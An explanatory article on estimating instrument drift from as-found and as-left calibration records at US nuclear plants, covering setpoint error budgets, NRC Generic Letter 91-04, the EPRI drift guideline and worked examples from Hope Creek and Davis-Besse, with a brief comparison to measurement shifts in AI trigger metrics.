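# Instrument drift analysis from as-found and as-left calibration records in nuclear plants, and its counterpart for AI trigger metrics

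## What drift is and why plants record readings before and after calibration

Nuclear power plants use instruments to measure a reactor's pressure, temperature, water level, coolant flow and neutron flux. Some of these instruments can shut the reactor down without an operator. Like most measuring devices, they drift slowly, so the same pressure may give a slightly different reading a year later. Technicians therefore calibrate each instrument from time to time by testing it against a known input and adjusting it if needed. They record its reading before any adjustment and again when they finish. Instrument drift analysis uses these paired records, often from many instruments over many years, to estimate how far a type of instrument drifts between calibrations. Plants use the estimate to check their shutdown settings and to argue for calibrating less often.

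*Instrument Performance Monitoring and Drift Trending and Analysis* (Bryant, 2013), the engineering standard for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, defines drift as a change in an instrument's output between calibrations that neither the measured quantity nor the environment explains. A reading that rises because the pressure rose is therefore not drift. A shift caused by a hotter room is an error, but engineers account for it separately from drift.

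A similar question arises for AI trigger metrics, which are measurements that should start an action, such as a pause in AI development, when they cross a set value. Their readings can shift when testers change the method or when top scores cluster near a benchmark's maximum, so someone has to work out how much of a change came from the AI systems and how much from the test.

### One pressure channel, from sensor to control rods

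The high-pressure trip on a four-loop Westinghouse reactor is an automatic rapid shutdown triggered by high pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. According to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description* (RPS stands for reactor protection system), four transmitters measure this pressure, one for each of four separate channels. In each channel, a processing module converts the transmitter's signal and sends it to a bistable, a switch that changes state when the signal reaches the trip setpoint. The bistable actuates relays in two parallel sets of logic. When two of the four channels have tripped, each set of logic opens its own circuit breaker. Either breaker alone can cut power to the rod drives, and the control rods then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction.

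Drift arises mostly in the transmitter and the analogue electronics, at the front of this chain. In a draft of its proposal TSTF-493, the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) expected no change in purely digital parts between tests, apart from test equipment error. The TSTF is an industry body that drafts changes to the technical specifications, the part of a plant's licence that sets its limits and test schedules.

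For a high-pressure trip, the plant's safety analysis, which calculates how accidents would unfold, assumes that the shutdown starts by the time the pressure reaches a certain value, called the analytical limit. The plant puts the bistable's setpoint far enough below this limit to cover the errors it expects of the channel. Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) gives the limit for the high-pressure trip at North Anna in Virginia as 2391.3 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). If the setpoint were also 2391.3, a channel that read 5 psi low would not trip until the true pressure was 2396.3, which is outside what the analysis covers.

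Drift is one of many such errors. Dominion's list for a channel has more than a dozen entries, including calibration accuracy, the test gauges, room temperature, supply voltage and changes in fluid density. Drift appears twice, once for the sensor and once for the electronics in the instrument racks.

Simple addition of all the entries would assume that every error reaches its worst value at the same moment and in the same direction. For independent errors that is very unlikely, and engineers usually combine them by the square root of the sum of their squares:

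$$E = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}$$

In an example with invented figures, a channel has an error of 0.3 from test equipment, 0.4 from room temperature and 1.2 from drift, all in percent of span (the width of the range that the instrument covers). These errors add up to 1.9, but the square-root rule gives 1.3, hardly more than the drift alone. If a longer calibration interval doubled the drift to 2.4, the total would rise to about 2.45, an increase nearly as large as the extra drift. Dominion gives 1700 to 2500 psig as the typical calibrated range of a pressurizer pressure transmitter, a span of 800 psi. On that span, the increase would add about 9 psi to the distance between setpoint and limit.

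The square-root rule works for errors that scatter in both directions. An error that always points the same way is a bias, and Dominion adds it at full size, outside the square root. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of Instrument Setpoints During Modifications* (1989), an inspection team at Indian Point 2 found early in 1988 that instruments in several loops had drifted in only one direction from calibration to calibration. The plant did not track the direction of the changes, and it had combined the errors for those loops by the square-root rule. Squaring removes the sign, so the rule treats steady drift in one direction as scatter, and the total can come out too small.

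### Which subtraction gives the drift

In an invented example, a channel should trip at 100.0. A technician feeds in a slowly rising test signal, notes the reading at which the channel trips, and adjusts the channel until it trips at 100.0. That is the as-left value, the reading at the end of a calibration, after any adjustment. Eighteen months later, a second technician runs the same test and the channel trips at 100.6. That is the as-found value, the reading at the start of a calibration, before any adjustment. She resets the channel to 100.1. At the start of the next calibration, it trips at 99.8.

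| Subtraction | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 100.6 − 100.0 (found, minus left the time before) | +0.6 | Drift over the first interval |
| 99.8 − 100.1 (found, minus left the time before) | −0.3 | Drift over the second interval |
| 100.1 − 100.6 (left, minus found the same day) | −0.5 | The technician's adjustment |
| 99.8 − 100.6 (found, minus found the time before) | −0.8 | The adjustment and the second drift together |
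| 99.8 − 100.0 (found, minus the desired setting) | −0.2 | Distance from the desired setting |

Only the first two rows are drift. A plant that recorded only as-found values would compute −0.8 for the second interval, but the instrument drifted by −0.3 and a technician's adjustment accounted for the rest. The last row measures drift from the desired setting. This mistake is easier to make because it gives the right answer for the first interval, where the technician happened to leave the channel at exactly 100.0. The second calibration left the channel 0.1 high, so the distance from the desired setting no longer equals the drift.

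Sometimes a technician finds the channel close enough and adjusts nothing. The as-left value is then the same as the as-found value, and the next drift counts from there. (Even the right subtraction picks up a little error from the test equipment on both days, which matters later when the numbers go into statistics.)

According to the NRC's summary, Westinghouse argued in a discussion of licensing terms that the trip setpoint is a controlled, as-left quantity, whereas the allowable value concerns an uncontrolled, as-found one. Because people choose only the as-left value, the as-found value carries the information about drift.

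### The two tolerances and the allowable value

As TSTF pointed out, nobody can set a physical instrument to an exact number, so the technician must leave it within a band called the as-left tolerance. If the tolerance in the example is 0.2 either side of 100.0, the 100.1 reading passes. The channel that tripped at 100.6 needed adjustment, and the one that tripped at 99.8 could have stayed as it was. Grand Gulf's standard recommends an as-left tolerance equal to the instrument's reference accuracy, which is the limit on its error under specified operating conditions. A healthy instrument should meet that limit easily on the day of its calibration.

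The as-left tolerance matters for safety because the setpoint calculation assumes that the channel begins each interval close to its setpoint. If a technician leaves the channel far from that setpoint, ordinary drift may carry it beyond what the calculation covers, and no one will know until the next test.

The as-found tolerance is wider. It is the two-sided band within which the plant expects a properly working instrument to read after a full interval in service, and it normally covers reference accuracy, drift and test equipment error. If the band is 0.7 either side of 100.0, the 100.6 reading falls inside it, so that instrument performed as expected even though it needed resetting. A value outside the band requires an evaluation before the channel goes back into service. The band has two sides because a channel that trips far too early is also not working properly, although early is the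 safe direction for a high-pressure trip. The method is somewhat circular, because the drift estimate comes from old calibration records and helps set the band used to judge new ones.

The allowable value is a limit in the plant's licence, set beyond the as-found tolerance. In the example it might be 101.0. If a test finds the setpoint past this limit, the channel is inoperable and the plant must take the action prescribed in its technical specifications. Dominion's engineers say the allowable value is usually 1 to 2 percent of span from the setpoint for simple trips at plants with Westinghouse's standard specifications.

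TSTF's draft explains why a second band is needed as well as the limit in the licence. Plants often set a channel more cautiously than the calculation requires, and the extra margin can hide a fault. The instrument may move much further than it should and still be on the safe side of the allowable value, so an operator who checked only the licence limit would pass it. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) notes that many older allowable values lacked a consistent, formal analysis, and it points to the as-found tolerance as the benchmark for judging a channel.

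Plants use these terms differently. In Dominion's report, the as-found tolerance at North Anna and Surry equals the licence limit, and the as-left tolerance does not apply. The report defines Kewaunee's as-found tolerance as a statistical combination of the errors and drift of the rack electronics. "Within as-found tolerance" can therefore mean different things in the records of two plants with the same owner.

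### How much drift matters

An advisory committee to the NRC reviewed all the event reports that plants filed for 1976, 1977 and 1978. One report in ten concerned a setpoint that had drifted beyond its licence limit, an average of 258 a year, according to the NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation*. The NRC still judged the effect on safety to be very small, and in 1986 it closed the issue without new requirements.

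Its reasons were mostly good. In a serious accident the measured quantities change quickly, so a setpoint that is slightly off causes little delay. Most safety functions can start on several kinds of measurement, and a drifting pressure transmitter does not affect a temperature sensor. Redundancy also helps. With two-of-four logic, three of the four pressure channels would have to drift in the late direction to delay the trip.

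The NRC conceded that redundant instruments do not drift independently, because they are identical, sense the same variable and work under the same conditions. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation* (2000) reports that in August 1999 an inspector found that six of twelve steam-generator level transmitters at one plant had drifted out of their licence limits after only two years of operation. Some had drifted past the values in the safety analysis.

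The NRC's remaining reason was that regular testing finds drift and corrects it. This one depends on how regular the testing is.

### Why plants want longer intervals

The calibration interval is the time between successive calibrations of the same instrument. For many safety instruments, it follows the refuelling schedule. A reactor runs for a fixed cycle and then shuts down to refuel, and plants do many calibrations during that outage, partly because some tests would disturb safe operation while the reactor is producing power.

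For years, the standard interval for such tests was 18 months. The NRC's *Surveillance Intervals in Standard Technical Specifications* (1983) says NRC staff based the figure on consultations with reactor and fuel vendors, operating experience, and the knowledge that some reactors would run on 18-month fuel cycles. The operating experience is the closest thing to a drift measurement in that account. Plants could extend any single interval by 25 percent to fit their schedules, so the longest permitted gap was 22.5 months.

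Then better fuel made 24-month cycles possible. The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) attributes the plants' interest to the "significant economic benefits" of running longer between refuelling outages. Under the old limit, calibrations were due by month 22.5, so a plant with fuel for 24 months would have to shut down early for any that it could not do at power, losing part of the benefit of the better fuel. With a nominal interval of 24 months and the same 25 percent allowance, the longest gap between calibrations becomes 30 months, a third longer than before.

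The old limits alone were not enough to predict how far an instrument would drift in 30 months, and manufacturers often could not predict it either. A vendor may specify a transmitter's drift over six months when the plant plans to calibrate it only every 24 months, and the NRC warned in 1991 that figures for long intervals might not be readily available from vendors. Plants did have their own calibration records, with an as-left value at the start of each interval and an as-found value at the end. Grand Gulf used such records when its owner, Entergy, asked in October 2012 to move to a 24-month cycle. Its engineers calculated the drift over past intervals, extrapolated it to the new interval and used the result in the setpoint calculations. The NRC permits such extensions, but its 1991 letter sets out seven actions that a plant should complete to justify one.

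## What a plant must show before it calibrates less often

The NRC sent the 1991 letter, Generic Letter 91-04, to every holder of a reactor operating licence or construction permit. It is guidance rather than a rule. Plants did not have to respond, and they could argue for a longer interval in another way, although the NRC warned that requests that departed from the guidance would take longer to review. Plants were still using the letter in 2025.

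The NRC treats calibrations more strictly than other tests. To test a valve's closing time less often, for example, a plant must conclude that the longer interval would have only a small effect on safety, check that its maintenance and test history supports this, and confirm that no assumption behind its licence fails at the longest permitted interval. It does not have to calculate how much less reliable the valve would become. Calibrations need more justification because the setpoint calculation includes a figure for drift, and a longer interval can make that figure wrong.

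The NRC calls the new maximum gap of 30 months between calibrations the bounding interval. Most calibrations would happen sooner, but the licence would let any channel go the full 30 months, so the plant has to show that 30 months of drift is acceptable. However, a plant that has always calibrated by month 22.5, the old limit, has no records of how its instruments drift in the seven and a half months after that.

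### What the old records have to show

For Action 1, the plant confirms from its as-found and as-left records that drift has stayed within acceptable limits over the existing interval, "except on rare occasions". If drift has exceeded the limits more often than that, the NRC says the interval should not increase, because drift would be a bigger safety problem in future. None of the other six actions rules out a longer interval so firmly. The plant where an inspector found six of twelve level transmitters outside their licence limits after two years would almost certainly have failed this check.

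The NRC did not define "rare" numerically. If the limits should contain 95 percent of readings, about two of forty calibrations will find a reading outside them even when nothing is wrong with the instrument. Ten would be hard to explain by chance.

The history should also show that the plant finds most faults through tests other than calibration. Operators compare and exercise their channels far more often than technicians calibrate them, so they will usually notice a dead transmitter long before its next calibration. If a plant finds most of its broken channels during calibration, a longer interval leaves those channels broken for longer.

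Under action 2, the plant must quantify drift for each instrument type, which the NRC defines by make, model and range, and for each application. This stops a plant from averaging an unstable model with a stable one. Application matters because two identical transmitters may age differently if one is somewhere hot.

The NRC wants each number "with a high probability and a high degree of confidence". The probability is the share of all drift values that the limit should cover, and the confidence is how certain it is, from a limited sample, that the limit covers that share. The 1991 letter gives no percentages. According to the NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025), which approved longer intervals at a plant in New Jersey, the main industry guideline uses 95 percent for both.

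A plant with only a few records for an instrument type can learn little from statistics. For very small samples, Hope Creek's method uses the square-root rule to combine the manufacturer's drift and accuracy figures with the error of the calibration equipment. The NRC's staff found this consistent with the current setpoint standard. However, this approach again relies on the manufacturer's drift figure, so it is only as reliable as the manufacturer's basis for that figure.

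Under Action 3, the plant extends its drift estimate to 30 months. It also lists every affected channel by its section in the technical specifications, so that a reviewer can check whether any are missing. An estimate for 24 months would not be enough. The plant could use the drift from an 18-month interval unchanged only if it could show that drift does not grow with time.

### Where the projected drift has to fit

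In action 4, the plant compares the projected drift with the drift allowed in its setpoint calculation. For example, if the calculation allows 1.0 percent of span and the projection is 0.8 percent, the setpoint can stay where it is. If the projection is 1.3 percent, the plant has two options. It can move the setpoint further from the analytical limit, which requires a licence change and raises the risk of an unnecessary shutdown because the trip is then closer to normal operating conditions. Or it can keep the setpoint and redo the safety analysis to show that the reactor stays within its safety limits with the larger error. The larger drift causes the request to fail for that instrument only if neither option works.

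Some instruments have no trip to compare their drift with. Operators and control systems use pressure, level and temperature readings from these instruments to bring a reactor to a safe shutdown. Under action 5, the plant confirms that they could still shut the reactor down safely with 30 months of drift in those readings.

Under Action 6, the plant checks that the assumptions in its setpoint and safety analyses match the pass marks in the test procedures its technicians use. This applies to calibrations, to channel checks (in which operators compare readings from instruments that measure the same thing) and to functional tests (in which technicians feed in a signal to see whether the channel responds). The NRC said that plants had run into problems when its staff asked them to confirm the match.

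A data sheet shows what is at stake. AmerGen's *Additional Information Supporting the Request for License Amendment* (2005) includes the calibration procedure for reactor water level at Clinton, a plant in Illinois that was also moving to 24 months. The NRC had asked for a sample procedure to see that technicians really had to reset the channel to within its as-left tolerance. For one channel's low-level trip, the sheet gives these values:

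| Entry on the data sheet | Inches of water |
|---|---|
| Desired trip setting | 8.9 |
| As-left band | 8.8 to 9.0 |
| As-found band | 8.6 to 9.2 |
| Licence limit | 8.3 |

If a technician finds the trip at 8.5, it is still on the safe side of the licence limit but outside the as-found band, so the channel has moved further than the plant expects. If engineers later change the drift in the setpoint calculation, the as-found band may have to change too. If nobody updates the sheet, technicians will keep judging the channel by an analysis the plant has replaced.

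For action 7 the plant describes how it will monitor drift after the change, to confirm that the instruments stay within the projection.

### The industry guideline and the NRC's exceptions

The 1991 letter specifies what a plant must confirm, but not how to do most of the arithmetic. It cites a 1982 industry standard on setpoints as a method for evaluating drift. Many plants analysed their calibration records statistically using TR-103335, a guideline from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research organisation.

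According to the NRC's Hope Creek evaluation, the staff wrote to EPRI in December 1997 that the guideline was generally acceptable for meeting the 1991 letter, except in certain areas. Plants that wanted to use the guideline then had to address those exceptions themselves. For Clinton, AmerGen wrote a twelve-page list that quoted or paraphrased each exception and replied to it.

The first item on the list is scope. The NRC had issued guidance only for extending calibration intervals from 18 to 24 months. It saw "significant unresolved issues" in using records from intervals of 18 months or less to justify intervals longer than 24 months. It also worried about failures that might develop in instruments left unattended for that long. AmerGen replied that it was asking for no more than 24 months, or 30 with the usual allowance.

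The next exception was about the term "time-dependent drift". The staff wanted it to mean that the uncertainty of drift, measured by its standard deviation across a group of instruments, changes with time. In an invented example, two transmitters have drifted by +0.2 and −0.2 after 12 months, and by +0.5 and −0.5 after 24 months. The spread has more than doubled, and the setpoint has to allow for it. An engineer who looked only at the average drift would miss this change, because the average is zero both times.

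AmerGen thought that neither the original guideline nor its first revision adequately determined whether the size of drift depends on the time between calibrations, so its engineers ran several tests of their own. When they had too few records for a test, they sometimes made the cautious assumption that drift grew with time.

The staff also noted that variation in technicians' work and in the instrument's own accuracy contributes to the difference between as-found and as-left values, along with drift and test equipment error. EPRI had already said in the guideline that the difference contains more than drift.

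EPRI published Revision 1 in October 1998, with methods for handling outliers, testing whether data follow a normal distribution and analysing time dependence. EPRI never submitted it to the NRC for review, but plants cited it anyway. When the Perry plant in Ohio did so, the NRC pointed out that its staff had not approved Revision 1. It asked Perry to confirm that the plant's additional spreadsheets covered the analyses the NRC recommended, and to list the main conservative assumptions behind the plant's projected drift values.

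In July 2013, the NRC told EPRI that Revision 1 introduced an error into computations. In a later summary, the staff described the error's safety significance as low but did not state which formula it affected or whether it made drift estimates too large or too small. After the July 2013 notice, any plant that cited the guideline had to supply additional information about how it had used it. The NRC asked EPRI for an updated version that it could consider for endorsement, and EPRI issued Revision 2 in January 2014 under a new number, 3002002556. When the staff reviewed Hope Creek's request more than ten years later, they still evaluated the parts of the method that the plant had used rather than simply accepting the guideline as a whole.

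### Hope Creek's request

PSEG Nuclear, which runs Hope Creek, applied in May 2024, and the NRC granted the request as Amendment 237 on July 17, 2025. Most of the request was for the usual change in test intervals from 18 to 24 months. The company listed 46 numbered test requirements, some for calibrations and some for other tests, and followed the 1991 letter for both.

PSEG had used Revision 2 of the EPRI guideline for its drift analysis, and the staff checked parts of the plant's method against NUREG-1475, the NRC's statistics handbook. One part was Grubbs' test, which the plant uses to flag a drift value as an outlier if it lies further from the average than a critical value in a table. Outliers can lie in either direction, so the plant needs a two-sided table, but the handbook's is one-sided. The staff verified that the plant had derived its critical values from the handbook's. If the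 plant had used the one-sided values unchanged, its threshold would have been too low and it would have flagged too many extreme values. Discarding them would have made its estimate of drift too small.

The staff also confirmed that a table in the handbook supplies the critical values for the plant's F test, which helps engineers judge whether a trend in drift over time is more than chance. They compared the plant's definitions and EPRI's formula for combining errors with the 2018 edition of the setpoint standard and found them consistent. These are all checks of method, so they would catch a wrong table but not a missing calibration record or one discarded for a bad reason.

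The more unusual part of the request concerned tests that Hope Creek had already extended to every 36 months, some of which PSEG wanted to extend to 48. Both intervals correspond to every second refuelling outage, the first on an 18-month cycle and the second on a 24-month cycle. With the 25 percent allowance, the longest gap between tests would grow from 45 months to 60.

The 1991 letter discusses tests done every 18 months, and in 1997 the staff said its guidance covered only extensions from 18 to 24 months. For tests other than calibrations, PSEG argued that the letter's reference to 18 months was "pretextual rather than prescriptive" and that the same reasoning applied to tests at 36 months. The NRC granted these extensions too.

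For tests other than calibrations, PSEG reviewed at least five operating cycles of results to support the move from 18 to 24 months, but only two to support the move from 36 to 48. Even if each of those two cycles supplied a test, a clean record would not prove much about a single component. A component that failed in a third of its intervals would still pass two tests in a row 44 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for five in a row. PSEG also looked for repeated failures among similar components, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger than the record of any one of them.

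The case for a longer interval also depends a good deal on how a plant classifies the failures it finds. At Hope Creek, one of the valves that vent and drain the scram discharge volume, which receives water when the control rods go in, did not close within the required 30 seconds. In another case, a valve indicated open but no water drained, because its stem had come loose from its actuator. PSEG classified each failure as unique and not a sign of deterioration over time, and the staff accepted the longer interval. That seems reasonable for two different faults, but a second valve with a loose stem would have made the first harder to call unique.

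The NRC's evaluation cites Fermi 2 in Michigan and Prairie Island in Minnesota as precedents, and other plants are following their example. PolicyRisk's *NRC Greenlights Safe Tweaks for Nuclear Plant Licenses* (2026) lists a request from St. Lucie Unit 1 for longer test intervals to support 24-month cycles. Despite the headline, the request was still a proposal, with public comments due by April 23, 2026.

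### The risk-informed route

Hope Creek could change most of these intervals without the 1991 letter, because in February 2011 the NRC had approved a Surveillance Frequency Control Program for the plant. This moved most test intervals out of the technical specifications and put them under PSEG's control. PSEG made the extension to 36 months under this programme. Such programmes follow NEI 04-10, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The plant estimates how much a longer interval would raise the risk of an accident that damages the reactor core, considers this along with other evidence such as the test history, and puts the decision to a panel of its own experts.

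Under the 1991 letter, an engineer checks whether this type of transmitter could be further off after 30 months than the setpoint calculation assumes, while under the risk-informed method the engineer mainly estimates how much less safe the whole plant would be. If the plant has four redundant channels and other kinds of measurement as backup, a little extra drift in one transmitter may hardly change the estimated risk, yet still exceed the drift allowance in the setpoint calculation. The calculation's drift assumption would then still be wrong, even though the estimated risk is low.

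They also differ in who decides. The NRC decides on requests under the 1991 letter, and it took about fourteen months over Hope Creek's. Under the programme, PSEG can change an interval itself but has to do extra monitoring. For equipment with a high risk significance, it has to track the performance of individual components or trains (the redundant sets of equipment in a safety system).

PSEG told the NRC at a meeting in February 2024 that it would take the slower route and use the 1991 letter instead of its own programme. Fermi 2 and Prairie Island had done the same, although they had such programmes too. PSEG probably chose this route partly because it needed a licence amendment anyway. Some of the intervals that had to change, including those for certain leak tests, were still in the technical specifications, so PSEG could not change them by itself. A new fuel cycle also affects dozens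 of tests at once, and a single amendment covers them all.

The NRC added a condition to Hope Creek's licence that exempts the approved changes from the programme's requirements only once. If PSEG wants to extend any of these intervals again, it has to meet those requirements.

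## Computing drift values from the calibration records

Under action 2 of the 1991 letter, a plant has to quantify drift for each type of instrument. Its engineers start by calculating one drift value for every calibration interval in the records:

$$d_i = \frac{AF_i - AL_{i-1}}{S} \times 100\%$$

Here $AF_i$ is the as-found value at one calibration, $AL_{i-1}$ is the as-left value at the calibration before it, and $S$ is the span. Dividing by the span lets engineers compare instruments with different ranges. A shift of 4 psi is 0.5 percent of an 800 psi span but 2 percent of a 200 psi span. Engineers keep the sign of the result because they later need to know whether a group of instruments tends to drift in one direction.

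### The Davis-Besse records

*Reactor Protection System High Flux Trip Setpoint Calculation* (2008) includes the calibration records behind its drift figures, so anyone can repeat the subtractions. The FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, sent the calculation to the NRC for review because it wanted to raise the reactor's licensed power slightly, using a more precise flow meter. The high-flux trip shuts the reactor down when the neutron flux, and therefore the power, gets too high.

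The trip has four channels. To test one, technicians feed in two signals that represent the power in the upper and lower halves of the core, and they record the voltage at which the bistable trips. The 0 to 10 V scale corresponds to 0 to 125 percent of full power, so a trip setpoint of 104.5 percent is 8.360 V. The test signals bypass the neutron detectors, so the records cover drift only in the electronics in the control-room cabinets.

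FENOC's licence required a test every 92 days. The records run from June 1999 to January 2007, and most tests were 81 to 87 days apart. These are six consecutive tests of channel 3, all with a desired setting of 8.360 V:

| Test date | As-found (V) | As-left (V) | Drift since last test (V) | Found minus last found (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2000 | 8.357 | 8.367 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 26 May 2000 | 8.348 | 8.348 | −0.019 | −0.009 |
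| 15 August 2000 | 8.347 | 8.347 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 7 November 2000 | 8.345 | 8.368 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 30 January 2001 | 8.376 | 8.361 | +0.008 | +0.031 |
| 24 April 2001 | 8.359 | 8.359 | −0.002 | −0.017 |

In February 2000 a technician found the channel at 8.357 V and turned it up to 8.367 V. In May it tripped at 8.348 V, so it had drifted by −0.019 V, or −0.19 percent of span. Subtracting February's as-found value instead of the as-left value would have given −0.009 V, less than half the true drift. In January 2001 the same mistake would have made the calculated drift almost four times too large.

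A drift of 0.019 V is large for this trip. In FENOC's calculation, the allowable value is 104.9 percent of full power, only 0.032 V above the setpoint. Channel 3 drifted downwards, towards an earlier shutdown, but the same drift upwards from the setpoint would have covered about 60 percent of that distance.

The mistake of subtracting the previous as-found value is easy to miss because technicians adjusted these channels in only 7 of the 114 tests. An engineer who made it throughout would still get 87 of FENOC's 93 drift values right, but the six wrong ones would include the largest drift in the set. Quality Magazine, a trade publication, also accepts a comparison of successive as-found values. Either subtraction works when nothing has been adjusted, and the magazine gives gauge blocks as an example of something nobody can adjust.

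An engineer can also start from the earlier as-found value and subtract the adjustment. For May 2000 that gives −0.009 − 0.010, which is again −0.019 V. The formula printed in FENOC's method adds the adjustment instead, which would give +0.001 V with the signs in FENOC's tables. The drift values in those tables are correct because FENOC calculated them from the as-left values.

Technicians check many instruments at several points across the range. Each point has its own drift, and averaging them would hide the largest. Another trip at Davis-Besse compares reactor power with coolant flow and with the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core. Technicians record readings for it at six points in each channel. Between 5 October and 28 December 1999, channel 1 drifted by +0.004 V at two points, +0.007 V at one, +0.003 V at another, and not at all at the remaining two.

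FENOC pooled all the points for this trip into one set of 521 values. But the six readings from one test come from the same equipment on the same day, so they provide less evidence than six separate intervals would. Engineers at Grand Gulf compare the drift at each calibration point with the limit.

### What measured drift contains

As the NRC's staff noted, the difference includes other errors besides drift, from the instrument's own accuracy, the test equipment and the technician's work. If $e$ stands for all the errors of a single test day, then

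$$AF_i - AL_{i-1} = \text{drift} + e_i - e_{i-1}$$

A measurement error that is the same at both tests cancels out. If a voltmeter reads 0.002 V high each time, the drift value is still correct. If the plant replaces the meter with an accurate one between the tests, a channel that has not drifted will appear to have drifted by −0.002 V.

For example, the voltmeter at FENOC's plant is accurate to 0.0008 V at the top of the scale, according to its specification. Two such errors, one from each day, combine by the square-root rule to about 0.0011 V. Of the 93 high-flux drift values, 53 are no larger than 0.001 V before any scaling for time, so meter error alone could account for more than half of them, though not for a drift of 0.019 V.

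Subtracting the specified sizes of these errors does not remove them. FENOC puts the reference accuracy of the high-flux electronics at 0.215 percent of span, or 0.0215 V, which is more than the largest drift in the records. That figure covers several kinds of error, including how far the instrument's response departs from a straight line. At a fixed test point, that departure should be nearly the same each time and cancel out. The remaining error is mostly the instrument's repeatability (how closely it gives the same reading for the same input), which the reference accuracy greatly overstates.

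If engineers leave the extra errors in, they usually overestimate drift. The overestimate is cautious for the setpoint because it places the trip further from the analytical limit. It is less cautious for the as-found tolerance because it widens the band and can let a deteriorating instrument pass. FENOC faced the same conflict over accuracy figures, noting that the larger figure is cautious for a setpoint and the smaller one for judging equipment. It used the smaller figures for its tolerances because the calculations behind the allowable value already covered the accuracy errors.

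### Records to leave out

Some pairs of readings do not measure drift at all. Grand Gulf's engineers screen each calibration before they add it to their database, and where a value is unusable they enter "No Data". Bryant's main rules come to this:

| What happened | As-found value | As-left value |
|---|---|---|
| A value is illegible or plainly miscopied, and the technicians cannot supply the right one | Leave out if affected | Leave out if affected |
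| Technicians replaced the instrument with another of the same model | Leave out and mark the instrument as new | Keep |
| Technicians repaired the instrument, or something connected to it such as a sensing line | Leave out | Keep |
| The plant changed the instrument's scaling | Leave out, unless it was read on the old scaling | Keep |
| The test equipment was faulty | Leave out | Leave out |

Engineers keep a repaired instrument's as-left value because the next interval starts there. Faulty test equipment makes both the as-found and as-left values unreliable, so the plant loses two drift values for every instrument tested with it, one for the interval that has just ended and one for the next. Engineers can often recognise the fault because several instruments in the same procedure appear to have drifted in the same direction, or because the error grows steadily across the scale.

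The formula doesn't measure drift correctly if the desired setting changes between tests. At Davis-Besse, technicians left high-flux channel 1 at 8.352 V in January 2002. By the next test, in June 2003, the plant had lowered the desired setting to 0.320 V, or 4 percent of full power, and the channel tripped at 0.326 V. The formula would give a drift of about −8 V. FENOC rejected 13 of its 110 pairs of successive high-flux tests because the desired setting had changed.

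FENOC also limited the length of the intervals it used. It wanted to estimate drift over 92 days, so it decided not to use intervals shorter than 46 days or longer than 115. When a test came too soon after the previous one, FENOC often left it out and calculated drift from the previous test to the next one. For example, technicians tested channel 2 on 17 October 2000, again 17 days later, and again on 9 January 2001. FENOC compared the January reading with the October one, which was valid because nobody had adjusted the channel in between.

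FENOC did not apply the limits consistently. Eight of the 93 values it used come from intervals outside them, ranging from 27 to 169 days. One is a rise of 0.003 V over 30 days in channel 4, which FENOC scaled to 0.0092 V over 92 days, making it the fifth-largest drift in the set. An engineer following the written rule would have left it out or merged its interval with the next one.

One of Grand Gulf's rules lets the engineer discard an as-left value outside the procedure's tolerance, which Bryant treats as an obvious copying error. That is reasonable if technicians always obey the tolerance and the engineer uses the one that applied at the time of the calibration. FENOC's 2008 calculation has an as-left tolerance of 0.007 V for the high-flux trip, but technicians left channel 3 at 8.348 V in May 2000, which is 0.012 V below the desired setting. The next test found it at 8.347 V, so the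 May reading was almost certainly genuine. Applying the 2008 tolerance to it could therefore lead the engineer to discard a good record.

Technicians sometimes cannot bring an instrument back within its as-left tolerance. Grand Gulf treats such an instrument as malfunctioning and leaves its last as-found value out of the drift analysis. The argument for this is that plants guard against broken instruments by other means, such as redundancy and frequent channel checks, and the drift allowance in a setpoint should describe working ones. But an instrument may drift a long way before it becomes impossible to adjust. Discarding its last reading then removes that drift from the analysis and makes the instrument model look steadier than it was.

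None of these rules allows an engineer to discard a value merely because it is large. Whether to discard a statistical outlier is a separate decision, and the engineer should look for a physical cause before making it.

### Which instruments belong together

One instrument rarely provides enough records. A transmitter calibrated every 18 months has only ten drift values after fifteen years. Ten identical transmitters would have a hundred, and engineers may pool these if they have good reason to think all ten drift alike. They usually start with the NRC's criteria of make, model, range and application.

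Grand Gulf's list of drift calculations shows how narrow the groups can be. The plant has undervoltage relays from two manufacturers, which trip after a set delay when the voltage falls too low. The engineers calculated one drift limit for the voltage at which a relay responds and another for its delay. For the delay, the projected 30-month limit is 0.045 seconds for one make and 0.327 seconds for the other. Different delay settings may explain part of this sevenfold gap, but a single limit for both makes would still suit neither.

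A narrow group is no guarantee that the instruments behave alike. The four high-flux channels at Davis-Besse have the same design, the same kind of location and normally the same setting. Before scaling for time, the standard deviations of their drift values are as follows:

| Channel | Number of values | Standard deviation (V) | Largest drift, either direction (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.0011 | 0.003 |
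| 2 | 23 | 0.0020 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.0047 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 22 | 0.0056 | 0.014 |

Channel 4 has about five times the scatter of channel 1. A few large values cause much of the difference, but each channel has more than twenty values, so chance is unlikely to explain it. FENOC pooled all 93 values, and its method has no step for comparing the channels. Its single drift limit is therefore larger than channel 1 needs, so a real fault there could go unnoticed, and it may be too small for channel 4.

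Dominion Nuclear Connecticut's *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding Instrumentation Technical Specification Changes* (2007), which concerns neutron monitors at Millstone Unit 2, makes the assumption even more explicit. The company assumed that electronics of the same manufacturer and model are typical of each other, so their data "may be pooled without further analysis". This may well be true of four identical monitors, but the company could have tested it with a quick comparison of their averages and scatter, since it already had the numbers in a spreadsheet.

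Grand Gulf's engineers can revise a group when the records show that it was a poor fit. If the instruments in one application keep producing extreme values, the engineers consider whether that application belongs in the group. If it does not, they remove its records and give it a separate drift calculation. When technicians install a different make or model, the old instrument's history stays in the database under a new label, and the replacement joins another group or starts a new one. This prevents the two instruments' records from being combined as if they came from one instrument.

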